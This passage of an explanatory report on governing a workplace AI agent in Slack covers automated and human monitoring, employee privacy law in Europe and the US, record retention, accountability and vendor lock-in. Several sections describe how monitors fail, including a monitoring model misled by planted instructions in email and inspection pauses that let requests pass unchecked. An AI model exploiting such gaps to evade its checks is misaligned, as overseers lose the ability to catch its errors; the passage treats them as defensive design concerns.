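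Reviewing whole sessions can save time. Twenty label changes in one thread probably have the same cause, so a reviewer who has read the request can check them all in a few minutes. But the reviewer learns less about the agent's work in general from 50 actions in three sessions than from 50 actions in separate sessions.

### Automated monitors

Software can check every action, and the simplest monitors are fixed rules. A program could compare each refund with the clinic's payments and flag any that returns everything the clinic paid that month. It would have caught the $900 refund within minutes and would flag any later refund like it. But such a rule catches only mistakes that somebody anticipated.

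A second language model can look for problems that nobody listed, such as a refund that doesn't fit the complaint, but it can also raise false alarms. Suppose it flags nine of the ten bad actions and wrongly flags 2% of the 990 good ones, which is about 20. A person would need almost an hour and a half to check the 29 alerts, and about a third of them would be real. If the agent took one bad action a day instead of ten, there would be about 22 false alarms for each real alert.

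These error rates are invented, and a firm would have to measure its own monitor's. It can't do that from the alerts alone, because the monitor raises no alert for the bad actions it misses. The random checks also let the firm count misses, which are the bad actions in the sample that raised no alert.

A monitoring model that reads the same email as the agent may be misled by it too. In the AM-Sentry study, a model that looked for planted instructions missed most of the subtly worded attacks. Monitors do better with facts that the agent didn't have or didn't use, such as the account number in the accounting system.

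A monitor that reads OpenAI's log files may not detect an action until half an hour after it happened. That may be soon enough to correct a ticket, but it is too late to recall a text message sent to 300 patients. Firms therefore need to check any action they can't undo before the agent takes it.

Anthropic's Inference hooks feature lets a firm's own software inspect and block requests. The descriptions in the compliance feed don't make clear whether it covers Claude Tag. According to Anthropic, if calls to the firm's software fail too often, inspection pauses until the software works again. The pause lasts at least three minutes unless an administrator ends it sooner. The firm chooses in advance whether Anthropic lets requests through unchecked during the pause or rejects them. Anthropic doesn't record the individual requests in the compliance feed during that time. Letting requests through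 is reasonable for tasks such as summarising a thread, but the firm should have Anthropic reject requests for refunds, since a clinic can wait a few minutes for its money.

### Reviewers who stop noticing

The 40% figure holds only if the reviewer recognises every bad action in the sample. Experiments suggest that people often miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for a target, in a task modelled on baggage screening. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of them. When 10% did, they missed 16%, and when only 1% did, they missed 30%.

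Ten bad actions in 1,000 is also 1%. If the firm's reviewer likewise missed 30% of the bad actions in the sample, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 40% to 1 − 0.965^10, or about 30%. Reading a log differs from searching an image, so the real figure could be higher or lower. But the result is another reason to focus review on risky actions, where mistakes are more common and the reviewer has more reason to keep looking.

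Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, which suggests that many of the misses came from responding too quickly. Other researchers later found the same tendency with more complex images, even when people could correct their answers. A firm can still easily let reviewers reopen actions they have approved, and avoid judging them by how many they review.

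Monitors can also make reviewers less attentive. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants monitored worse than people without the aid because they missed events it didn't point out. Some also followed its advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A reviewer who sees only a monitor's alerts could easily come to assume that actions without alerts are safe.

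The firm can measure how well its reviewer catches mistakes by planting some. It might add 20 invented actions to the review queue over a month, including a refund of both charges where the clinic had paid twice, and count how many the reviewer reports. If the reviewer reports 14, the detection rate is 70%, though with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The reviewer should know that the queue contains planted mistakes, but not which ones they are. Some should carry no alert, because a reviewer who finds only the flagged mistakes adds little to what the monitor already catches.

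## Employees' privacy, records and responsibility for the agent

The records that let a firm check its agent also describe the employees who work with it. Late one Friday, the example firm's support lead writes in #support, "can't face another call from that clinic, barely slept this week". Four colleagues see it, one sends a sympathetic emoji, and by Monday newer messages have pushed it off the screen. Without the agent, a manager could find the remark by scrolling back, but few would try. With the agent, a manager who asks how support is coping may get the remark in a summary that leaves out the late hour and the emoji.

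The same messages show how each person works. A manager could ask for a table of everyone's typical reply time over the past quarter and have it in a minute. The support lead would come near the bottom because she lets some clinics wait on purpose, and the timestamps don't show why.

Employers have good reasons to keep and read these records. Staff write them on the firm's accounts, refunds depend on them, and managers have always judged people's work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) describe oversight by managers as inherent in employment and recognise productivity, property and safety as legitimate aims. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which more than 70% of managers said their firm had software that instructed staff, tracked them or assessed their work.

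In a February 2025 Eurobarometer survey, over 70% of Europeans thought that AI and robots improve productivity at work, and 84% wanted them managed carefully to protect privacy. Their caution has some support. Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled studies of electronic monitoring in 2022 and found no evidence that it improved performance (a correlation of −0.01), but it was associated with slightly more stress (0.11). Most of those studies concerned older tools, such as call and computer tracking, so they are weak evidence about agents that also help the people they observe.

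### What European data protection law asks for now

The closest precedent concerns a chat account that Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer in Romania had him open to answer customers. The employer monitored the account for about a week in 2007, collected 45 pages of messages, some of them to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect his private life. Its courts hadn't properly examined whether the employer had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go. The employer's ban on private use of its computers was not enough to decide the case.

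The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, makes the firm responsible for the personal data its agent handles. The firm needs a specific purpose, may use only the data that purpose requires, and must tell employees about it. A specific purpose is hard to set for agents because they can do so many different tasks. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI & Data Protection* reports that Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), thinks this creates pressure to define purposes broadly. A purpose such as "to help staff work" would cover the table of reply times without letting employees know the firm might make one. If the purpose were "to answer questions about clinics' accounts and tickets", a manager who wanted the table would have to justify a new purpose and tell employees about it.

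Consent seldom works as a legal basis for processing employees' data, since an employee can hardly refuse. Employers usually rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against their employees' interests. Legitimate interests alone aren't enough for health data, and the support lead's remark about sleep could count as such data. The simplest precaution is to tell the agent never to save notes about anyone's health, mood or family.

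A firm must also write a risk assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. European regulators list nine signs of high risk and say that two are usually enough to require an assessment. A workplace agent shows at least three: systematic monitoring, new technology and effects on people in a weak position, which regulators say includes employees. TrustArc, which sells privacy software, reports that France's regulator also recommends an assessment when agents act outside the firm on someone's behalf, for example by sending messages. The example firm should therefore complete an assessment before it adds the agent to a channel.

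Employers can also be held responsible when employees share each other's messages. In January 2026 the Belgian regulator ruled that sharing private messages in a work WhatsApp group was unlawful, and held the employer responsible although an employee had shared them, according to Lexgo's *The use of work-related chat groups*. By the same logic, the firm would be responsible if someone pasted a colleague's sick note into #support and the agent repeated it.

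Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, made a plug-in for Slack and Teams that estimated employees' stress from their messages. Employees chose whether to use it, and the employer could ask only for a combined report. The Italian regulator, the Garante (2026), inspected the company in June 2025 after press reports and issued a warning, but no fine, in May 2026. Mondaq's *Analysis of Work-Related Stress Using AI* traces the decision mainly to an article of Italy's privacy code that limits what employers may find out about their workers. Voluntary use and averaging did not remove the regulator's concern. Averages also give little anonymity in a small group. In a support team of six, a jump in the average during one person's bad week can reveal whose stress rose.

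### What the AI Act adds, and when

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover software that inferred irritation from the support lead's voice during a call, but normally not software that inferred it from her typed words. She would have the same objection to both, and software that analyses her text still has to comply with the GDPR and national law. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) reports that the Garante invoked the AI Act as well as the GDPR against Myndoor.

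The Act's main employment rules treat AI for hiring, managing or evaluating workers as "high-risk". An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. That exemption may not last for a workplace agent, since vendors change theirs every few weeks.

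Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. The table applies the Commission's draft guidelines to the example firm.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Summarises a thread about a billing fault | No | It doesn't evaluate anyone |
| Warns an employee privately that a reply is going to the wrong clinic | No | Only the employee sees the warning |
| Sends the manager each person's reply times every week | Yes | It monitors performance |
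| Gives difficult clinics to whoever has the best ratings | Yes | It allocates work by individual behaviour |
| Gives clinics to whoever is on shift | No | Availability is a neutral criterion |

The Commission reads "monitor" and "evaluate" as alternatives, so the weekly list counts even if the agent never comments on it. It also counts responsiveness to clients and patterns of interaction with colleagues as behaviour, and a chat archive records both. But it refers to systematic monitoring, so a manager's single question about reply times may fall outside, though the same query run every Monday probably wouldn't.

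The European Commission's *Employment* page says that using AI to answer new employees' common questions isn't part of recruitment, but may become high-risk if it feeds into performance reviews. For example, an agent that helps a trainee with refunds isn't high-risk, but it may become so if it also tells the manager that the trainee asked about refunds four times.

McCann FitzGerald's *EU AI Act* points out that having a manager make the final decision doesn't by itself change a system's risk class. A system that profiles workers also can't use the Act's exemption for minor tasks. Vendors will probably describe their agents as general assistants, which keeps them out of the high-risk class. A firm that then turns one into a performance monitor can take on the vendor's legal duties, including risk management and technical documentation. Those duties are a strong reason for a 200-person firm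 to leave the weekly list alone.

### Works councils in Germany

If the example firm were in Germany and its staff had elected a works council, the firm would need the council's agreement before switching on the agent. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical systems intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "intended" broadly, so the rule covers any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose. In 2022 the court applied the rule to Microsoft's Office 365. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

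In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Employees there used private accounts in a browser, and the employer couldn't see what they did. With a shared agent the employer can, because the agent's work appears in channels and administrators can read its notes.

The employer must also inform the council in good time when it plans to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Negotiations take months, which employers dislike, but they can produce a written agreement that bars reports on individuals, sets deletion dates and names who may open the agent's notes. Employees elsewhere could ask for the same terms, but they would have no right to block the agent until they get them.

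### Consent to AI meeting notes in the United States

American employers may generally read messages on their own systems. Some states require them to give notice, and New York employers must do so in writing when they hire someone. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses in California must notify people before using software to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions on matters such as pay, work allocation or dismissal.

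Most of the disputes are about meetings. Federal law lets one participant consent to a recording for everyone, but about a dozen states, including California, require consent from everyone on a confidential call. In August 2025 Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, which makes note-taking software, in a federal court in California. Brewer, who had no Otter account, alleges that the software recorded a call without Brewer's consent and that Otter uses recordings to train its models. Another suit, filed against Fireflies.AI in Illinois that December, alleges that the company's note-taker collected participants' voiceprints without written permission. In an earlier case, *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), the judge let callers sue over Google's AI listening to their customer service calls because Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it did so. A contract that forbids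 the vendor from using recordings this way is therefore worth having.

Slack's own notes for huddles, its audio calls, avoid part of the problem. According to Slack, everyone in the huddle gets a notice when the notes start, anyone can stop or delete them, and they don't work with guests or outsiders. Stanford University IT's *New AI Tools Arrive in Stanford Slack* adds that participants can leave if they object. But a trainee may not feel able to leave a huddle with a manager. Any member can also set notes to start automatically for every huddle in a channel, which makes the notice easier to ignore.

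Slackbot can take notes in other meetings as well as huddles. Salesforce's *Meet the new Slack* advertises that Slackbot "listens in the background of your meetings". An employee who uses it on a call with a clinic should ask everyone for permission at the start and write down that they agreed.

In November 2026 Slack let administrators choose between AI notes with a transcript and AI notes alone, for which it creates no transcript. Notes alone leave less to leak or hand over to an opponent in court, and employees may speak more freely if nobody can search their exact words. But software still listens to the call, so the question of consent remains. The notes are also harder to check. If they record that the support lead "agreed to refund the clinic" when she had only offered to ask, she has no transcript to point to. A firm that chooses notes alone should have an attendee correct them the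 same day. For disciplinary meetings, it would do better to keep AI out altogether.

### Records that outlast the message

Firms' retention schedules set how long they keep each kind of record. Slack can delete messages automatically after a set period, for a single conversation, a workspace or a whole organisation. Deleting a message doesn't delete what an agent saved from it. If the example firm keeps Slack messages for a year, Slack will then delete the support lead's Friday remark, but anything Claude Tag saved from it while working in that thread could remain.

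| Copy | Team plan | Enterprise plan, one-year setting |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The message in Slack | Goes after a year | Goes after a year |
| Claude's transcript | Stays until someone deletes the channel's data | Goes after a year without activity, plus up to 30 days |
| A note Claude saved | Stays until someone deletes it | Stays until someone deletes it |

Under Anthropic's rules as of early December 2026, the retention periods a firm sets for its ordinary Claude chats don't apply to Claude Tag, though an administrator could easily assume they do. On the Enterprise plan, a reaction counts as activity, so one thumbs-up in the eleventh month restarts the one-year period.

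When a former employee asks for their data to be erased, a firm on the Team plan can remove a transcript by deleting everything Claude has recorded in that channel or by asking Anthropic for help. Deleting the person's Claude account does not delete their private conversations with Claude. The firm may refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim, but not merely because the product has no button for deleting it. Employees also have a right to a copy of their data, but Anthropic's standard exports leave out Claude Tag's transcripts and notes.

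Litigation can require a firm to keep records it would otherwise delete. If a clinic threatens to sue an American version of the firm over a suspended account, the firm has to preserve relevant records from then on, including the agent's transcripts and notes as well as emails. If the firm destroys them on purpose, a court can tell the jury to assume they would have hurt the firm's case. On the Enterprise plan, automatic deletion is irreversible and can't exempt a single channel, so the firm has to switch it off everywhere or copy the #support transcripts first. On the Team plan, Claude keeps everything, which makes preservation easy but gives the clinic's lawyers more records to request.

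A lawsuit against a vendor can also disrupt its deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the Team plan but not Enterprise, and lasted until September. Firms that had promised their clients 30-day deletion could do little about the order.

Records can also help employees. Union Syndicale's *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT* describes a worker who got an automated dismissal reversed after logs showed that a data entry error had triggered it. Deleting everything after 30 days would protect the support lead's Friday remark, but it could also destroy the evidence she needs to contest a bad review.

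### Who answers for the agent

Firms are legally responsible for the AI agents they deploy. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* summarises the British regulator's view that this holds however autonomous the agent is. A Canadian tribunal had already reached a similar result for a simpler system in 2024, when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong answer it gave about fares. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

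Responsibility for an agent can easily end up divided among several people. An administrator connected the payment system, the finance head set the refund limit, a programmer who has since left wrote the routine, and anyone in #billing can edit the notes. Each of them could reasonably think that somebody else was watching the result. Each agent should therefore have one named owner, with a deputy. The owner should come from the team that uses the agent, because an IT administrator can tell whether a login works but not whether a refund note is right. The owner also needs the authority to switch the agent off without asking anyone.

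The owner's main tool is an inventory of agents, which for 200 people can be one spreadsheet. Each agent's line should give its purpose in a sentence, its channels, its logins, its standing routines, who may see its records and the date of the next review. The inventory should also include personal agents that act in shared tools. The support employee who connects one to the ticket tracker probably won't think to report it, so the administrator should compare the inventory with the tracker's list of connected apps.

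Rules about changes can be short. For example, any member may correct an ordinary note, only the finance head may change a note about money, and a second person approves any new login. Claude Tag doesn't enforce the rule about money notes, so the owner has to check it in the weekly review. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, also lists a second person's approval among its measures, along with separate memory compartments and strict retention periods.

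An incident plan needs to name the person who stops the agent and the way to stop it. Turning Claude Tag off deletes nothing, but uninstalling the app from Slack deletes all the workspace's data on Anthropic's side, including the transcripts needed to work out what went wrong. An administrator who panics might well uninstall it. Any automatic deletion the firm has set up continues after Claude Tag is turned off and has to be turned off separately. If the agent exposes personal data, the GDPR gives the firm 72 hours from discovery to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European Commission has proposed a longer deadline.

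Retiring an agent follows the same steps with less urgency. The owner saves the notes and transcripts the firm must keep, ends the routines, cancels the agent's account in every connected tool and only then disconnects the workspace. Cancelling the accounts is easy to forget, and an unused login to the payment system still works. The firm should disconnect the workspace in Claude's settings rather than by uninstalling the app in Slack, because Anthropic's audit log records only disconnections made in Claude's settings.

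### Guidance for agents, and what is voluntary

Most official guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary. In January 2026 Singapore published a governance framework for agents, advising firms to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep named people accountable, add technical controls and train the staff who use it. In February the US standards body, NIST, began an initiative on agent standards, including how agents identify themselves. NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, covers most of the steps above. The table compares it with the European rules for firms that use AI.

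| Step | NIST framework | GDPR | AI Act, high-risk uses |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Responsible people | Document roles and lines of communication | The firm must be able to show that it complies | Give oversight to competent people with authority |
| Inventory | Keep one, scaled to the risk | Record how the firm uses personal data, with some exemptions | Public bodies register their use |
| Incidents | Plan the response and recovery | Report data breaches | Report serious incidents to the vendor and regulator |
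| Retirement | Phase systems out safely | Delete personal data the firm no longer needs | No specific step |
| Status | Voluntary | Binding now | Binding from December 2027 |

Firms can't be fined for ignoring the Spanish and British documents themselves, but the regulators that wrote them also enforce the GDPR in their countries and will presumably consider them when judging a firm's memory settings. One general duty in the AI Act also already applies, whatever the agent's class. Firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the July 2026 amendments, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

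Customers can make voluntary standards binding by contract. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a firm assigns roles, assesses its systems' effects on people and keeps event logs, and outside auditors can certify that it meets the standard. No law obliges the example firm to get the certificate, but a hospital group that buys the firm's appointment software could require it in the contract.

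## Who ends up holding the firm's knowledge

Even a firm that gives its agent a named owner, an inventory entry and a certificate can find after two years that few employees know how the firm works. Once people rely on an agent, knowledge can pass from individual employees into a shared store. Employees whom colleagues used to consult can lose influence to whoever controls the agent's access and notes. The vendor can also end up holding the store, so that the firm reaches its own working knowledge through a subscription. These shifts need separate evidence, because a firm may welcome the shared store and still object to the vendor holding it.

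### Asking the agent instead of a colleague

Suppose the analyst in #billing had asked the support lead why clinics get 30 days to pay. The analyst would have learned the reason and that the support lead is the person to ask about clinics' payments. The support lead would have learned that the reason had never reached billing. Transactive memory, a group's sense of who knows what, depends on small exchanges like this. If the agent answers instead, the analyst may get the reason faster, but the two colleagues learn nothing about each other.

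Anthropic's August 2025 study of its own engineers and researchers found that Claude had become the first place they took questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude, though they were also asking far more questions than before. Another said they relied on their team 80% less, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. About half reported no change in how their team collaborated.

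Several people Anthropic interviewed brought up mentoring. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but added that the juniors got better answers and learned faster. The juniors may learn the code sooner, while the senior engineer hears less about what confuses them.

Some engineers also worried about what they had stopped learning. Someone who tracks down a hard fault by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and learns how the system fits together. One engineer, who used to explore every setting of a new tool, now had to ask the AI about things they could once recall in conversation. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skill to check Claude's work but may lose that skill by handing the work over. A few engineers did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice. Another admitted to getting rusty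 but expected the skills to come back if needed.

Finished work can also become a worse guide to who knows what. In one example from the study, an engineer who normally worked on servers and databases used Claude to build a complicated user interface. The designers were surprised, and the engineer explained that Claude had done it. If the engineer had kept quiet, the designers might have sent their next interface question to someone who couldn't answer it.

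This evidence doesn't show how common these changes are. Anthropic got 68 of its 132 survey responses by posting in internal channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people directly, then interviewed the first 53 who responded. The answers weren't anonymous, and all the respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They mostly used Claude Code, where one person works with the assistant in private. A shared agent could affect colleagues differently.

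There is some evidence that people value and seek colleagues' feedback less when AI is involved. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, gave 248 American knowledge workers short descriptions of work situations, some with AI and some without. After each one, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. Ratings were 0.24 points lower on average when the situation involved AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41), followed by proofing (0.26). The drop for looking things up was 0.12, which could have been due to chance. Participants weren't very inclined to ask colleagues for help with lookups even without AI.

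Participants' inclination to seek help differed little between AI that assisted with the task and AI that took it over, or between general and more specialised assistants. Whether colleagues could see the AI use mattered a lot. Participants were 0.31 points less inclined to seek help when they used AI privately than when they used it in a shared workspace. Assuming the situations were evenly split between private and shared use, visible use lowered help-seeking by only about 0.1 points compared with no AI, and private use lowered it by about 0.4.

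Participants were saying what they would do with imaginary colleagues, and they were chosen because they already used AI several times a week and didn't distrust it. Still, the result gives some reason to ask a workplace agent questions in a channel rather than in a direct message. In #billing, the support lead can see the analyst's question and add what the agent left out.

The firm can also have the agent name people. An instruction such as "when you explain a rule, say who decided it and who to ask about exceptions" would send the analyst to the support lead for what isn't in the notes. Someone has to keep those names up to date, or the agent will refer people to employees who have left.

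### What newcomers gain and experts stop adding

New staff benefit most from a shared store. Anthropic writes in its article on Slack that in a firm that works in public channels, a newcomer starts with the team's history instead of an empty inbox. A trainee at the example firm can ask how support usually handles a double charge without guessing who might know. The answer also remains available after the person who worked it out has left.

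The best field evidence comes from an older kind of system. In *Generative AI at Work* (2024; published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers for a large seller of business software. An assistant built on GPT-3, a model from 2020, monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

Access to the assistant let workers solve 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, and the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Workers with the assistant did as well after two months on the job as workers without it did after more than six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best workers to everyone else, since less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones.

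Workers who use such a tool might learn from it, or they might rely on it without learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by studying outages, such as one in September 2020, when an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could take and almost no chats got suggestions. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still finished chats 15–25% faster than before they had it. The gain was small after one month of use and larger after three, and it appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

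*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) treats this result as an exception because most studies measure people only while they have the tool. The evidence is also limited. Outages were rare and lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and the researchers could measure only how long chats took, not whether the worker solved the problem.

The assistant also left more of the work to people than a workplace agent does. Workers who sent its suggestions saw how customers reacted and could learn from that. An employee who asks an agent to sort out a double charge and gets back only "Done" sees neither the charges nor the reasoning. The lasting gains from suggestions may therefore not extend to work that people delegate completely.

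A newer field experiment found a similar pattern among novices and a worse one among experts. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which ran at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, around the beginning of 2024. Alibaba randomly gave some of its support staff an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem.

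Weaker staff gained the most. The top fifth of staff got lower ratings, and more of their customers contacted support again. Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted these experts' routine, since they handled several chats at once and spent longer away from each chat when they used it. Over-reliance probably wasn't the cause, because they used the assistant less than others. The example firm's support lead, who has her own way of deciding which clinic can wait, might have the same trouble with an agent that drafts every first reply.

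Experts may also add less to the store over time. In the American study, the best workers followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions, although the quality of their work fell slightly when they had it. The assistant was trained partly on their conversations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best workers contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions may handle new problems worse. They found no sign of this during the study. At Alibaba, customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures when staff had the assistant. This saves time but could leave less detail in the records that an agent builds its notes from.

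### What stays behind when someone leaves

If the support lead takes a job at another software firm, the example firm keeps the agent's notes on how she handled clinics, such as "call publicly funded clinics before suspending them" and "don't chase payments in the last week of the school holidays". She keeps her judgement but loses the notes, the routine that sorted her morning queue and the instructions she had refined for two years.

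In *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, Crimmins argues that workplace agents could make it harder to change jobs. Lawyers and compliance officers have always taken their way of reasoning with them, Crimmins writes, but an agent they use for years comes to reflect how they order questions, when they escalate a doubt and how they read an ambiguous rule. When they leave, what the agent has picked up stays with the employer as an "agentic shadow", and they start again elsewhere.

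This is an opinion piece with no data on whether anyone has turned down a job for this reason. Crimmins raises the obvious objection that people have always taught colleagues who stayed behind, and answers that a trained colleague becomes an independent thinker who may reinterpret the lesson, whereas an agent can repeat a recorded pattern unchanged for years. That is a problem for the employer too, because the note contains the support lead's rule about school holidays but not her knowledge of when to break it.

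Crimmins proposes that the firm keep its data and the professional keep their method, but the two are hard to separate in practice. "Check whether a new card needs an official's approval" is a general method, while "the northern clinics' approvals take four weeks" is about customers and belongs to the firm. A firm could let departing employees take a short written account of their methods after a manager has checked it for customer information. Writing the account would also help the employee's successor.

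Employees may also hold back knowledge if they expect an agent to replace them. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management do a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a discount. Software turned their output, written reasoning and conversations with simulated colleagues into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for doing such work. Each participant reviewed the skill and then decided whether the organisation could reuse it. For some participants, the skill would go to an AI system, and for the others, to human professionals.

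Participants were less likely to let an AI reuse their work than to let a person do so. Those deciding about people mostly cited helping others, while those deciding about AI wrote more about losing control and being replaced. Among participants who did let an AI reuse their work, fewer shared their conversations than their output or reasoning, partly because conversations contained sensitive information and were easy to misread out of context.

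Workplace agents learn mainly from conversations, usually without anyone asking the speakers' permission each time. Some people will probably move delicate discussions into direct messages, where the agent can't learn from them. Participants in the study expected to share more if they kept some control and got credit, though some preferred to stay anonymous. The firm could offer to name the person whose advice each note records, which would credit the support lead and tell the analyst whom to ask.

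### Who can change the answers

Before the firm had the agent, the support lead had some influence because people needed her to explain things. She could also be out, in a bad mood or wrong, and nobody could inspect her memory. The agent's notes are easier to check, but many people can change them, and their changes affect what the agent tells everyone who asks.

Under the rules described earlier for Claude Tag, control over its answers is spread roughly like this:

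| Who | What they control | How others might notice a change |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Any member of a channel | That channel's notes and routines | They see the request in a thread, or ask Claude for its list |
| Whoever writes a channel's standing instructions | How Claude handles every request there | Results change, or they read the instructions |
| Administrators | Which tools Claude can use in each channel | Claude reports that it can't reach something |
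| Owners | The files that hold the notes | They compare the notes with an earlier copy, if the firm has one |
| Anthropic | Which notes apply where, and which model reads them | They read the documentation |

Suppose someone in finance, under pressure to collect money sooner, asks Claude in #billing to change the note "Grace period: 30 days" to "Grace period: 14 days unless the clinic has asked for longer". The employee may believe this is the rule. Staff ask Claude about overdue clinics 12 times each working day. If the firm reviews its notes every Friday and the edit is made just after a review, Claude will give 60 answers based on the new note before anyone checks it. If each review has a 70% chance of catching the edit, Claude will give an average of 60 ÷ 0.7, or about 86, such answers before it is caught. One of them could lead the firm to suspend the clinic that has a written promise.

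A colleague who misremembered the rule would have misled only the people who asked, and someone else might have contradicted the colleague. The agent gives everyone in #billing the same wrong answer, so their agreement looks like confirmation.

Standing instructions can have even more influence because people who act on the results may never read the instructions. According to Todorova, the lawyer Molly Villagra wrote the rules that Claude applies to every document in Anthropic's legal review channel. Claude once flagged three points in a newsletter that it could have checked itself. Villagra asked it to do such checks in future, and Claude added this to its instructions for all later reviews.

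One sentence from one lawyer thus changed how Claude reviews everyone's documents. This was a sensible use of authority because Villagra is responsible for those reviews. As a safeguard, Villagra also has Claude go through the lawyers' feedback each Friday and propose changes to the instructions for Villagra's approval. In a channel where anyone can make such a remark and nobody approves the change, the last person to comment has the same influence. The example firm's notes about money would therefore benefit from the same safeguard.

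Administrators also shape the answers when they choose what the agent reads. An agent answering in #billing, for example, can't use what the lawyers wrote in #legal. Anthropic's article on Slack calls a private channel a blind spot for every agent that reports on it, and recommends working in public unless there is a reason not to. That is reasonable for most work, but the lawyers have a reason to keep their channel private, so they have to post elsewhere the part that others need, such as "talk to us before shortening any clinic's grace period".

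Owners can open the files behind the notes, so one person can see how different teams work, which used to take years in several jobs. An Owner could also delete an awkward note, and colleagues might never find out. The firm can protect itself by storing important rules in its code repository, which records every change. Programmers there already review one another's changes, and the finance head could review changes to a finance rule. This would also keep the rules outside the vendor's product.

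### What the vendor holds

The best-known argument about vendors comes from *Up the Stack*, by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and the writer Akash Kapur. It starts from the economics of AI companies. Several companies sell models of similar quality, their costs are similar, and customers can switch easily. Economists expect competition under these conditions to push prices down towards the cost of serving each request, a result known as the Bertrand paradox.

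That would make it very hard for the industry to recover its spending. Narayanan and Kapur start from estimates that investment will reach $4–8 trillion by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years at a 5% net profit margin would take $16–32 trillion in revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output. They conclude that AI companies will try to sell products that are harder for customers to switch away from than a model.

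The most ambitious of these products is an agent that works with every team, and they name Claude Tag as perhaps the first one from a major AI company. Such an agent collects the firm's unwritten knowledge and becomes part of how teams work. They write that unless someone builds a way to move that knowledge elsewhere, the agent becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired".

Several things can make it hard for a customer to leave an AI vendor. Notes, search indexes, custom instructions and workflows can pile up around the model, so a firm could lose what it has built even if switching models is easy. Staff may also lose practice at doing the work unaided and learn to use only one vendor's product. Contracts can include long commitments and prepaid credits. Once customers can't easily leave, the vendor may be able to charge for results, such as a fee for each ticket the agent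 closes.

An Anthropic engineer said in the 2025 study that the biggest obstacle to using Claude was the "cold start", because the engineer knew how the team's code worked and Claude didn't. An agent with accumulated notes on the firm no longer has that problem, but a competing vendor's agent would still have it on its first day.

The argument rests on history and economic theory, and it doesn't measure any firm's switching costs. Claude Tag had barely launched when Narayanan and Kapur wrote. They also acknowledge opposing forces: large customers will demand a way out before they sign, open standards could make agents easier to replace, and firms may resist the idea of a digital worker.

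The point about unwritten knowledge also needs some adjustment, because Claude Tag's notes are short pieces of text that are easy to copy. A firm could paste 200 of them into a document in an afternoon, and another company's model could read them. The session transcripts, routines, logins and staff habits are harder to move. Microsoft's Work IQ is a bigger problem, because much of what it adds is inferences in an index that nobody can read through.

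In *The Real Claude Tag Question Is Context Ownership*, the newsletter alphasignalai advises firms to "rent the agent, own the memory". Since members can already read and correct Claude Tag's notes, the newsletter focuses on whether the firm could use them elsewhere. Like Anthropic, it recommends keeping longer instructions outside Claude's memory, in the firm's own documents, tickets and repositories. It also suggests five questions to ask before a wide rollout, which are answered below for the example firm on Anthropic's Team plan.

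| Question | Answer for the example firm |
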